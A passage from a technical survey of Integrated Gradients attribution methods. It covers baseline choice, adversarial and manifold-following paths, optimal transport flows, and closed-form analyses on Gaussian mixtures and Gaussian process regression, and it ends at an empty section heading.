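- Weak dependence: within each region $U_k$, the map $S(x)$ does not depend on $x$, only on $w_k$ and $b_k$.
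- Completeness: there is a function $\phi$, not constant in $S$, such that $\phi(S(x), x) = f(x)$ for all $f$ and $x$. With a baseline $x_0$, the condition is $\phi(S(x), S_0(x_0), x, x_0) = f(x) - f(x_0)$ for all $f$, $x$ and $x_0$, where $S_0(x_0)$ is the saliency map of the baseline.

This version of completeness is weaker than the axiom used so far, because the attributions only have to contain enough information to recover the output, not add up to it. Even so, according to the theorem, no saliency map can in general have both properties for piecewise-linear models.

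The proof works by counting parameters. Within a region, weak dependence means that the map turns $D+1$ parameters, the weights and the bias, into $D$ numbers. Two different linear functions must then share a map, and $\phi$ cannot return the right output for both throughout the region. This assumes that the map varies continuously with the parameters, since otherwise one number could encode two by interleaving their digits. If the baseline is in another region, the output difference depends on $2D+1$ numbers (two sets of weights and the difference between two biases), but the two maps supply only $2D$.

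Srinivas and Fleuret name two exceptions: when the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece, so the biases cancel, and when the network has no biases. Choi and colleagues mention only the first, and infer that the baseline should be close to the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with the function

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1,\\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

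The table shows IG from their baseline of $(0,0)$ and from a closer one at $(1.1, 1.1)$.

| Input | Gradient | IG from $(0,0)$ | IG from $(1.1,1.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(2.5, 3.5)$ | $(1.2, 0.4)$ |
| $(2, 2)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(2.7, 0.9)$ |
| $(4, 4)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(10, 6)$ | $(8.7, 2.9)$ |

At all three inputs, a small change in $x_1$ has three times the effect of the same change in $x_2$. IG with baseline $(0,0)$ ranks the features differently each time, because part of its path runs through the region where $x_2$ matters more. With baseline $(1.1, 1.1)$, the path stays in the input's region, and IG always attributes three times as much to $x_1$ as to $x_2$.

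Srinivas and Fleuret call the results for the first two inputs counter-intuitive, and they are if attributions should measure local sensitivity. But if attributions should explain how the output rose from 0 to 6 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, IG correctly favours $x_2$, since 4 of the 6 units came from the first region.

The theorem also gives less support to proximity than Choi and colleagues suggest. Even from $(1.1, 1.1)$, IG does not have weak dependence. For the input $(1.2, 4)$ it returns $(0.3, 2.9)$, which gives $x_2$ the larger attribution. With a fixed baseline, the usual completeness axiom rules out weak dependence, because attributions that sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ have to change whenever $f(x)$ changes, including within a region. Within one region, the plain gradient does have both of Srinivas and Fleuret's properties, because $w_k^\top(x - x_0)$ recovers the difference in output.

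Nor do Srinivas and Fleuret themselves recommend a nearby baseline. They use no baseline, and give credit to the network's biases as well as to the features:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

For the saturation example $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, this assigns the whole output to the leading constant 1 and nothing to the feature.

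### When the distance becomes small

Let $d = x - x'$, and let $L$ be the bound on the Hessian from the previous section. The average of a partial derivative along the path differs from its value at the input by at most $L\lVert d\rVert/2$, so

$$\left|\mathrm{IG}_i - d_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| \le \frac{L\,|d_i|\,\lVert d\rVert}{2}.$$

When the baseline is close to the input, IG is therefore almost exactly the gradient times the difference between them, and saturation becomes a problem again. In the saturation example with input 2, every baseline above 1 gives an attribution of 0. The feature gets a nonzero attribution only if the baseline is outside the input's linear region, but the argument from weak dependence requires the baseline to be inside it.

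The direction of the baseline also matters. Suppose it lies at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the input, in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If $g$ is the gradient at the input, then $d = \varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert$ and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{\varepsilon\, g_i^2}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Under this approximation, no attribution is negative, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class. For $2x_1 - x_2$, the two features get 80% and 20% of the change, the same split as IDGI gives. Choi and colleagues' baselines should come close to this case on a two-class model, where each step of their search follows the gradient of the class probability.

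Choosing the baseline this way also makes the output almost certain to rise along the path from baseline to input. Within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input, the gradient differs from $g$ by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the score rises along the whole path if $L\varepsilon < \lVert g\rVert$. A rise in confidence along such a path therefore mostly reflects the choice of baseline.

Random baselines near the input behave differently. If we add weak Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the image and average IG over many draws, the gradient terms cancel. On a smooth model, feature $i$ then gets about

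$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2},$$

which measures curvature instead of slope.

### Adversarial baselines

An adversarial example is an input changed too little for people to notice but enough to make the model give a different answer. Choi and colleagues find their baseline with projected gradient descent, a standard way of making such examples.

Zhuo and Ge (2024) argue in *IG²* that a good baseline should belong to a different class according to the model, look like real data, and be related to the input. They say a black image meets none of these criteria, and a random training image from another class fails only because it is unrelated to the input. An image made with the smallest adversarial change that switches the class is related to the input but usually doesn't look like real data.

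Zhuo and Ge's method also starts from the input and follows gradients. It moves the network's internal representation of the image towards that of a reference image from another class. They write that adversarial attacks differ only in keeping the result near the input, which Choi and colleagues' rescaling also does. They claim that their baseline stays realistic, but the quantity they minimize does not enforce this.

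An attribution from an adversarial baseline shows which small change to the input would lower the score most, while one from an empty image shows how much each feature contributed to the score. Suppose the score is $x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ is the strength of an object's outline and $x_2$ that of a faint texture, and the input is $(1, 0.02)$, which scores 1.2. From the empty image at $(0,0)$, IG returns $(1, 0.2)$, so the texture gets 17% of the credit. From a nearby baseline in the direction of steepest descent, the texture gets 99%.

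Choi and colleagues defend the second kind of contrast. They argue that fixed baselines bring in assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that may not hold for the model, whereas their method leaves only "the model's own predictive bias". If an invisible change in texture can overturn a prediction, a developer may want to know that about the model.

This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the search also depends on choices that do not come from the model, such as the distance of 0.25 and the use of Euclidean distance. In the example, measuring the texture in units a tenth as large changes the score's formula to $x_1 + x_2$, and the nearby baseline then splits the credit equally between the two features. The method therefore loses affine scale invariance. It also loses linearity, because the baseline depends on the model.

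Pixels share a scale, but the choice of distance measure still matters. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* argues that this choice determines whether a change to an image is meaningful or adversarial. Its method measures distance with features from robust vision models, so that small steps correspond to changes people can see.

### Straight lines and the data manifold

A baseline can be very close to a photograph and still be unlike anything in the training data. Two real photographs can be far apart, and the images on the straight line between them are blends that look like double exposures. Many researchers assume that real images lie on or near the data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A straight line between two points on a curved surface generally leaves it. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between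 $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is about 0.29 inside the circle, where there is no training data.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, keep the path on a learned version of this surface:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and decode the code back into an image.
2. Train the classifier on the decoded images, with the original labels.
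3. Encode the baseline and the input.
4. Find the path between the two codes whose decoded images trace the shortest curve in pixel space.
5. Integrate the classifier's gradients along the decoded path.

If $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small step $u$ in the code changes the image by $Ju$. The length of a path $\gamma$ between codes is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top J^\top J\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt.$$

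Unlike the geodesics of Salek and Enguehard, this path does not depend on the gradients of the explained model.

Zaher and colleagues report clearer heatmaps and much better resistance to attacks like the one Dombrowski and colleagues designed. However, the formula measures the length of a path, not how common the images along it are, so a short path can still cross a gap in the data. Zaher and colleagues also trained their classifier on the autoencoder's output rather than on the original photographs.

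There is a further difficulty, which even a perfect surface would not remove. Compare the models

$$F = x_1, \qquad G = x_1 + 5(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2).$$

$F$ and $G$ agree at every point of the unit circle, so they cannot be distinguished using data on the circle. IG from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ gives $(-1, 0)$ for $F$ and $(4, -5)$ for $G$. Integrating along the circle instead of the straight line gives the same results, because both models are additive. This path stays on the circle, where the data lie, but the partial derivatives of $G$ also measure how the output changes when the input moves off it.

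Keeping the path on the data manifold therefore controls where the method evaluates the model, but not the directions in which it differentiates. The problem disappears if the gradient runs along the manifold, and Zaher and colleagues cite evidence that the gradients of robust classifiers come closer to this. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes another approach, choosing the baseline so that the attributions line up with the manifold.

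### Transport paths and their collapse to straight lines

To choose the path, Zhang and colleagues look for the flow that turns a reference distribution, such as Gaussian noise, into the distribution of real images with the least kinetic action, which is the average squared speed of the moving points. This is the optimal transport problem with quadratic cost. To explain an image, they follow the flow backwards to a noise image, which serves as the baseline, and integrate the classifier's gradients along that path.

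The exact flow is infeasible to compute for images, so a trained network approximates it. The network is given a point on the line between noise $z_0$ and an image $z_1$, and learns to predict the displacement $z_1 - z_0$. A second round of training, on pairs that the first network produced, made the flow straighter and the attributions more consistent. Between networks trained from three random starts, the average similarity of the heatmaps rose from 0.72 to 0.91, where 1 means identical.

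Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their paths stay on the data manifold. Images partway along the flow follow neither the noise distribution nor the data distribution.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* proves that with exact quadratic optimal transport the paths are straight lines, so the method is IG with a different baseline. The proof assumes that both distributions have densities and finite variances. Suppose a flow carries a noise image $x_0$ to a real image $x_1$, and let $D = x_1 - x_0$. We can write its path as a straight line plus a deviation,

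$$\gamma(t) = x_0 + tD + \xi(t), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0.$$

The kinetic action of this path is

$$\int_0^1 \lVert\gamma'(t)\rVert^2 dt = \lVert D\rVert^2 + 2D^\top\!\int_0^1 \xi'(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \lVert\xi'(t)\rVert^2 dt.$$

The middle term is zero because the deviation starts and ends at zero. For any pairing of noise with images, the action is therefore lowest when there is no deviation, and what remains is the average squared distance between the paired points. Optimal transport chooses the pairing that minimizes this average. With that pairing, no two points moving along their lines meet on the way, so a single flow can carry them all. If $x_0^*$ is the noise image paired with $x_1$, the path is

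$$\gamma^*(t) = (1-t)\,x_0^* + t\,x_1,$$

and the path integral is IG with baseline $x_0^*$.

Zhang and colleagues also state this consequence, and say the transport's real contribution is the choice of baseline. Their trained flows are not exactly optimal, so the paths still bend somewhat. On a set of small photographs, they compared the learned path with a straight line from the same baseline. The straight line did slightly better on tests that delete pixels, and the learned path on tests that insert them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* likewise found no consistent benefit from bending the path.

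Low kinetic action is also a poor guide to the quality of an attribution, because the action depends on timing. A point that has covered a fraction $t^{10}$ of a straight line at time $t$ has more than five times the action of one that moves along the same line at constant speed, yet the attributions are identical.

The baseline that optimal transport selects need not represent absence either. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reference noise has the same distribution. Optimal transport then moves nothing, so every input is its own baseline and every attribution is zero. Photographs differ greatly from this case because their pixels are strongly correlated. But analysts often rescale tabular features to mean 0 and variance 1, and Zhang and colleagues name continuous tabular data as a natural next step.

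### Replacing the baseline with a distribution

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace each point on the path with a probability distribution. For images, every pixel value starts as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on the scale that the classifier uses. Along the path, its mean moves to the actual value and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. The method, called Reveal-IG, attributes changes in the expected output

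$$G = \mathbb{E}[F(z)],$$

where $z$ is an image drawn from the current distribution. Each pixel value gets credit both for the shift in its mean and for the narrowing of its distribution. The attributions sum to the change in expected output, so completeness no longer refers to the output at the input itself unless the final distribution narrows to a single point.

Narrowing can give credit to a feature that gets none from IG. For $F = x^2$ at the input $x = 0$, IG with a baseline of 0 gives 0 because the input equals the baseline. In Reveal-IG, the expected output falls from 1 to $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$, so the feature gets about $-0.94$. This negative credit is reasonable, since learning that $x$ is 0 rules out the larger outputs that other values would give.

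Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to what lies on any one line. Murphy and Shrestha placed a small bump in a two-dimensional function and moved it in a circle around the baseline, always far from the input. When the bump crossed the straight line from baseline to input, IG changed sharply, while Reveal-IG changed less.

However, the method does not keep the model's inputs similar to its training data. It draws each pixel value independently, so the classifier receives photographs covered in noise. The version for tabular data takes every value from the training set, but it combines values from different rows and can produce records that no real case would match.

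## Gaussian mixtures solved by hand

Researchers can use a few lines of algebra to check proximity, curvature and rising output for every baseline and input on a Gaussian mixture. They can check these properties on an image network only numerically, one image at a time.

A Gaussian mixture describes data that come in clusters. Class $k$ has a bell-shaped density $N_k$ around a mean $\mu_k$, and a weight $\pi_k$ equal to its share of the data. In the simplest case, every bell has the same width $\sigma$ in every direction, so

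$$N_k(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{\pi_c N_c(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j N_j(x)}.$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule, and gives the probability that a point at $x$ belongs to class $c$.

### Probability, gradient and Hessian

Expanding the square in the exponent gives a term $-\lVert x\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels from $p_c$. What remains is a softmax of the logits

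$$z_k(x) = \frac{\mu_k^\top x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \pi_k,$$

which are linear in $x$. The class log-probability is therefore

$$\log p_c(x) = z_c(x) - \log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}.$$

Let $m(x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\mu_k$ be the average of the means, weighted by the class probabilities at $x$. Differentiating once gives

$$\nabla \log p_c(x) = \frac{\mu_c - m(x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

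The gradient points from the average mean towards the class's mean. It shrinks to zero deep inside the class's cluster, where $p_c$ is close to 1 and the average mean is close to $\mu_c$.

For the Hessian we need the gradient of each probability, which is $\nabla p_k = p_k(\mu_k - m)/\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the derivative of $m$ gives

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\sum_k p_k(x)\,(\mu_k - m)(\mu_k - m)^\top.$$

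The sum is the covariance matrix of the class means, with each mean weighted by the probability of its class at $x$. It does not depend on the class $c$, so the log-probabilities of all the classes have the same Hessian.

### Why two classes are too easy

With two classes, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top x}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

These log-odds are linear, so feature $i$ gets the attribution $(\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{2,i})(x_i - x_i')/\sigma^2$ on every path, and even a one-step sum is exact. A test on them therefore cannot distinguish IG from Guided IG or any other path method.

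Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds makes the test only slightly harder. The attributions now depend on the path, because the probability is a curved function of the log-odds and so has mixed derivatives. But along a straight line, the partial derivatives stay in fixed proportion to one another, so IG divides the change in the same proportions as for the log-odds. It is also easy to check whether the output rises along the line, because the log-odds change at a constant rate and so the probability only rises, only falls or stays constant.

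### How large the curvature can be

To bound the Hessian, take any direction $v$ of length 1. Then

$$v^\top H v = -\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\operatorname{Var}_p\big(v^\top\mu_k\big),$$

where the variance is over classes picked with the probabilities at $x$. If $D$ is the largest distance between two means, the numbers $v^\top\mu_k$ lie in an interval of width at most $D$. The variance of numbers in such an interval is largest when half the probability sits at each end, which gives $D^2/4$. Hence

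$$\lVert H(x)\rVert \le \frac{D^2}{4\sigma^4}.$$

This is a value of $L$ that we can put straight into the general bound on the numerical error of IG.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same variance argument to show that a small change in softmax's inputs changes its outputs by at most half as much. Softmax is the special case with $\sigma = 1$, equal weights and one unit vector per class as the means, so $D^2 = 2$. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that no constant smaller than 1/2 works.

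The bound can be loose for other arrangements of the means. For three equally weighted classes on a line, with means $-3$, 0 and 3 and unit variance, $D = 6$ and the bound is 9. Reaching it would require a point where the outer classes have probability 1/2 each, but they tie only at 0, where the middle class has almost all the probability and the value is only 0.2. The largest value is about 2.25, near the boundaries at $-1.5$ and 1.5.

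### At most one turn

Let $d = x - x'$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the second derivative of the log-probability is

$$\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\log p_c\big(x' + \alpha d\big) = d^\top H d = -\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\operatorname{Var}_p\big(d^\top \mu_k\big) \le 0.$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the log-probability is concave along every line. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) proves that minus the log of a softmax output is convex in the logits, so the same holds for any softmax classifier with linear logits.

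The slope of a concave function can only decrease. The log-probability, and with it the probability, can therefore rise and then fall, but it can never fall and then rise. It rises all the way to the input exactly when it is not falling at the input, which means

$$(x - x')^\top\big(\mu_c - m(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

For a given input, whether this condition holds depends on where the baseline lies relative to the hyperplane through the input at right angles to the gradient there. Baselines on the hyperplane, or on the side the gradient points away from, give rising output, and those on the other side do not. If the input is at a peak of the log-probability, the gradient is zero and every baseline satisfies the condition.

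The baseline's distance from the input does not affect whether the output rises along the line between them. Moving the baseline further back along the same line leaves it on the same side of the hyperplane, so this cannot stop the output from rising. If the log-probability is falling at the input, moving the baseline closer does not help, because the log-probability also falls along the last stretch of the line, however short.

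The three classes on a line show both cases. The probability of the middle class is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-4.5}\cosh 3x}.$$

| $x$ | $-3$ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p(x)$ | 0.011 | 0.978 | 0.904 | 0.817 | 0.679 |

From a baseline at $-3$ to an input at 1, the probability rises from 0.011 to 0.978 and then drops to 0.817. From a much closer baseline at 0.75, the probability falls all the way to the input, while from 1.25, which is equally close, it rises all the way. The confidence-lowering search of Choi and colleagues, started from 1, would move to values above 1, and from any baseline there the output rises all the way to the input.

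The outputs for the outer classes never turn in this way. The class with mean 3 gains probability on every path from left to right. In general, if no other mean lies further than $\mu_c$ in the direction of travel, the output rises for every input. A turn requires a class with others on both sides, which is another reason two classes make a poor test.

### A worked example

Take three equally weighted classes in the plane with unit variance and means

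$$\mu_1 = (0,0), \qquad \mu_2 = (2,0), \qquad \mu_3 = (0,2).$$

We explain the log-probability of class 2 at the input $(2,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$. Leaving out the equal weights, the logits are $0$, $2x_1 - 2$ and $2x_2 - 2$, so

$$\log p_2 = 2x_1 - 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{2x_1-2} + e^{2x_2-2}\big).$$

At the baseline, the three probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. At the input, the logits are 0, 2 and 0, so the probabilities of the first two classes are swapped. The log-probability of class 2 rises by exactly 2, from $-2 - \log(1 + 2e^{-2})$ to $-\log(1+2e^{-2})$.

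#### The attributions

The partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_2}{\partial x_1} = 2(1-p_2), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_2}{\partial x_2} = -2p_3.$$

Increasing $x_1$ always helps class 2. Increasing $x_2$ always hurts it, because it moves the point towards the mean of class 3.

On the straight line, the point is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. Substituting $u = e^{2\alpha}$ turns the integral for $x_2$ into a standard one:

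$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = -2\int_0^1 p_3\,d\alpha = -\int_1^{e^2}\frac{du}{u^2+u+e^2} = -\frac{1}{q}\left[\arctan\frac{e^2+\tfrac12}{q} - \arctan\frac{3}{2q}\right],$$

with $q = \sqrt{e^2 - 1/4} \approx 2.672$. This is about $-0.274$, and completeness gives $\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2.274$.

A path that changes one feature at a time needs no integral, since each attribution is just the change in log-probability on one segment.

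| Path | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 2.274 | $-0.274$ |
| $x_1$ first | 2.097 | $-0.097$ |
| $x_2$ first | 2.519 | $-0.519$ |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley-Shubik) | 2.308 | $-0.308$ |

The attributions have the same signs on every path, but the size of the negative attribution to $x_2$ varies by a factor of more than five. When $x_2$ moves first, $x_1$ is still 0 and class 3 is closer in probability to class 2, whereas when $x_2$ moves last, class 2 is already much more probable. The mixed derivative is $4p_2p_3$, and its integral over the rectangle between the two one-at-a-time paths is 0.422, which is exactly the amount of attribution that shifts between the features when the order changes.

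The attributions also depend on which output is explained. Along the same straight line, IG for the probability gives 0.799 to $x_1$ and $-0.118$ to $x_2$. IG for the linear logit $z_2$ gives 4 and 0, so the negative attribution to $x_2$ disappears. An equally valid logit, the log of the unnormalized Gaussian, $-\lVert x-\mu_2\rVert^2/2$, gives 2 and $-0.5$.

#### The three path properties

The slope of the log-probability along the straight line falls from 3.36 at the baseline to 0.64 at the input. Since the slope is still positive at the input, concavity implies that the output increases along the whole line. On both paths that change one feature at a time, the output falls while $x_2$ changes.

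Other baselines can be worse. The output rises from the baseline to this input exactly when the baseline satisfies $x_2' \ge 2x_1' - 3$. The mean of class 2, at $(2,0)$, does not satisfy this condition. The probability falls from 0.867 at that baseline to 0.787 at the input, although $(2,0)$ is less than half as far from the input as $(0,0)$ is.

The largest distance between means is $2\sqrt2$, so the Hessian's norm cannot exceed 2, and along this path it stays below 1.2. With $L = 2$ and 20 steps, the general bound on the error in the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.22. The sum gives 2.206 instead of 2.274, an error of 0.07. For $x_2$, the sum is correct to three decimal places because the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-0.213$ at both ends of the path, so the errors made as it falls and as it rises again almost cancel.

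The baseline is 2.24 from the input, and whether that satisfies proximity depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$, which the model does not determine. The baseline is close to the data because it is the mean of class 1, and the mixture's density halfway along the path is almost the same as at the baseline.

Moving the baseline closer to the input changes the attributions without improving the other properties much. With the baseline at $(1, 0.5)$, the output still rises, and IG assigns 0.760 to $x_1$ and $-0.137$ to $x_2$. The magnitude of the attribution to $x_2$ has grown from 12% to 18% of the attribution to $x_1$, and it approaches 25% as the baseline approaches the input along the line.

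### Unequal covariances

Most of this depends on the classes having the same shape. Let class $k$ have its own covariance matrix $C_k$. Brinkmann, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Unimodal Bases*, derive the Hessian of the log-density of such a mixture, as part of a method for finding realistic paths between data points. Subtracting it from the Hessian of $\log N_c$, which is $-C_c^{-1}$, gives the Hessian of the class log-probability:

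$$H_c = \sum_k p_k C_k^{-1} - C_c^{-1} - \operatorname{Cov}_p\big[C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\big].$$

If all the classes share one covariance matrix $C$, spherical or not, the first two terms cancel, leaving $-C^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}_p[\mu_k]\,C^{-1}$, so the log-probability is still concave along every line.

If the covariances differ, the first two terms no longer cancel, and for a class wider than its rivals they can outweigh the covariance term. Suppose two equally weighted classes on a line both have mean 0, one with standard deviation 2 and the other with 1. The probability of the wider class is

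$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-3x^2/8}}.$$

From a baseline at $-1$ to an input at 3, the probability drops from 0.421 to 0.333 and then climbs to 0.936. Because it is rising at the input, the test that works for equal covariances would wrongly indicate that it rises along the whole path. Whether it does now also depends on the distance between the baseline and the input. The probability rises all the way to 3 from a baseline at 0 or 1, but falls first from any baseline to the left of 0.

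With more classes, the probability of a class can change direction more times along a line. For example, suppose a mixture has three equally weighted classes, a wide one with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 and two narrow ones with means $-3$ and 3 and standard deviation 1. From left to right, the probability of the wide class starts near 1, drops to about 0.17 near the first narrow mean, recovers to 0.94 at the centre, and then drops and recovers again. The probability of the narrowest class in a spherical mixture can't drop and recover like this, because the first two terms are never positive for that class and its log-probability remains concave.

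The curvature bound also fails, for example with two classes that have mean $(0,0)$ and variances $(1,4)$ and $(4,1)$ along the two axes. The classes have equal density on the diagonals, but the gradients of their log-densities grow further apart with distance from the centre, so the Hessian grows without limit along the diagonals. The Hessian is still bounded on any one path, but the bound depends on where the path runs.

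Unequal covariances do not always make attribution harder, though. In the example with the diagonals, the log-odds are $\pm 3(x_2^2 - x_1^2)/8$, with the sign depending on which class comes first. This is additive, so every path again gives the same attributions for the log-odds. With two classes, the path matters for the log-odds only if the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrices differ.

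### Raw sums of densities

A test can also use the Gaussian densities themselves as outputs, without turning them into class probabilities, as Choi and colleagues do in their three-Gaussian illustration. A single density is easy to analyse because its logarithm is a concave quadratic, so along a line the density rises until the point closest to its centre and then falls.

A sum of bumps can rise again. For a mixture with equal spherical covariances, the Hessian of the log-density is

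$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}I + \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\operatorname{Cov}_p[\mu_k].$$

The covariance of the means enters with a plus sign here and with a minus sign in the class log-probability. The same spread between clusters that keeps a class log-probability concave therefore creates valleys in the density. With two equally weighted clusters, a valley appears between them once $D$ exceeds $2\sigma$. At $D = 6\sigma$, the density halfway between the means is 2% of its value at either mean. Brinkmann and colleagues note that a path between well-separated clusters has to cross such a region of low density.

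Far from the data, a density is nearly flat, but a class log-probability can still be steep. At five standard deviations from its centre, a bump of height 1 has a slope of about 0.00002, so a path that starts there accumulates almost no attribution for a long way. If another class $j$ dominates, the gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ is close to $(\mu_c - \mu_j)/\sigma^2$ at any distance.

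The two outputs also measure different things. In the model with means $-3$, 0 and 3, a point at $x = 10$ almost certainly belongs to the right-hand class, although the density there is practically zero. Attributions for the density explain how typical a point is, not why the classifier assigns it to one class over another.

### Gaussian process regression

Some models in practical use are sums of Gaussian bumps. Gaussian process regression fits a function to $N$ training points by treating the unknown function as random and computing its distribution given the data. With a prior mean of zero, its prediction is

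$$F(x) = \sum_{n=1}^N \alpha_n\, k(x, x_n), \qquad k(x,x_n) = \sigma_0^2\exp\!\left(-\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x_{n,j})^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right).$$

The kernel $k$ is the squared exponential, the usual choice. It centers a bump on each training point $x_n$, with width $\ell_j$ along feature $j$. The weights $\alpha_n$ come from solving a linear system and can be negative.

Since IG is linear in the model, the attributions of $F$ are the same weighted sum of the attributions of single bumps. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, solve the integral for one bump exactly. Their formula becomes easier to read if we rearrange it around the point where the line passes closest to the bump's centre. With $d = x - x'$, let

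$$a = \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{\ell_j^2}, \qquad t_n = \frac{1}{a}\sum_j\frac{d_j(x_{n,j}-x_j')}{\ell_j^2}, \qquad e_{n,i} = x_i' + t_n d_i - x_{n,i}.$$

The closest point is at position $t_n$ on the line, and $e_{n,i}$ is its offset from the centre in feature $i$. Then

$$A_{n,i} = \frac{d_i^2}{a\,\ell_i^2}\big[k(x,x_n) - k(x',x_n)\big] - \frac{d_i\,e_{n,i}}{\ell_i^2}\,J_n, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_n \alpha_n A_{n,i},$$

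where $J_n$ is the average height of the bump along the path:

$$J_n = k(x' + t_n d,\, x_n)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2a}}\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac a2}\,(1-t_n)\right) + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac a2}\,t_n\right)\right].$$

The error function, erf, measures areas under a bell curve, and every scientific software library includes it.

The first term of $A_{n,i}$ divides the change in the bump's height among the features in proportion to the square of the distance each one moves, measured in units of the bump's width along that feature. The second term moves credit between features and sums to zero over all of them, so completeness holds for each bump separately.

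For example, a bump of height 1 and width 1 centred at $(1,0)$ has the value 0.607 at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, so the first term is zero. The second term gives 0.359 to $x_1$, whose increase moves the point towards the centre, and $-0.359$ to $x_2$, whose increase moves it away.

The output is not guaranteed to rise in general, because the prediction can go up and down as often as needed to fit the training data. Curvature is easier to bound. If all the widths equal $\ell$, each bump's Hessian has its largest norm at the bump's centre, so the norm of the whole model's Hessian is at most $\sigma_0^2\sum_n|\alpha_n|/\ell^2$.

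#### Attributions with error bars

Gaussian process regression also gives the uncertainty of its predictions. Butler and colleagues prove that the IG attributions of a Gaussian process are themselves Gaussian processes, because differentiating, integrating or rescaling a Gaussian process produces another one. Each attribution therefore has a mean and a variance that measures its uncertainty, and both have closed-form expressions for the squared exponential kernel.

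The variance of a feature's attribution is zero when the feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, and it generally grows with the distance between them. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues fitted 500 noisy samples of $\sin(x_1)\sin(2x_2)$, kept the baseline at the origin and moved the input along the diagonal to $(10,10)$. The variance of both attributions grew as the input moved away from the baseline.

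The growth can be much larger than the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose there are no data yet, both widths are 1, and the input is $(t,t)$. Working out the variance of each attribution from their formula gives

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\,t\,\operatorname{erf}(t),$$

which is about $8.9\,\sigma_0^2$ at $t = 10$. The variance of the change in output never exceeds $2\sigma_0^2$. The errors in the two attributions mostly cancel in the sum, so a model can be fairly sure how much the output changed and very unsure which feature changed it. This is an argument for a nearby baseline that does not depend on step counts or rising output, although the attributions themselves usually shrink with the distance too.

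Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, computed the same attributions with a finite sum, reasoning that the squared exponential kernel would need approximate integration anyway. The exact formulas make that approximation unnecessary for regression. Butler and colleagues compared the formulas with finite sums on a wine-quality model with 11 features. The trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule came much closer to the exact values than sampling at the end of each step did.

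Classification is harder because the Gaussian process passes through a sigmoid or softmax function, so the attributions are no longer Gaussian. Seitz approximates their mean with a Taylor expansion.

Related models also allow exact Shapley values. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes them and their uncertainty for Gaussian processes with separate terms for each feature's own effect and for interactions. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) covers kernels that are products of one factor per feature, such as the squared exponential. It removes a feature by replacing that feature's factor with 1. For the squared exponential, this treats the feature as if it matched every training point, which no single baseline value could do.

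## Two published tests on Gaussian bumps and clusters

Choi and colleagues use a curve made of three Gaussian bumps to illustrate how their unlearning method finds a baseline. Ward and colleagues use two Gaussian clusters to compare the straight-line path with the paths behind Shapley values. Both set-ups are simple enough to check by hand.

### The unlearning method in detail

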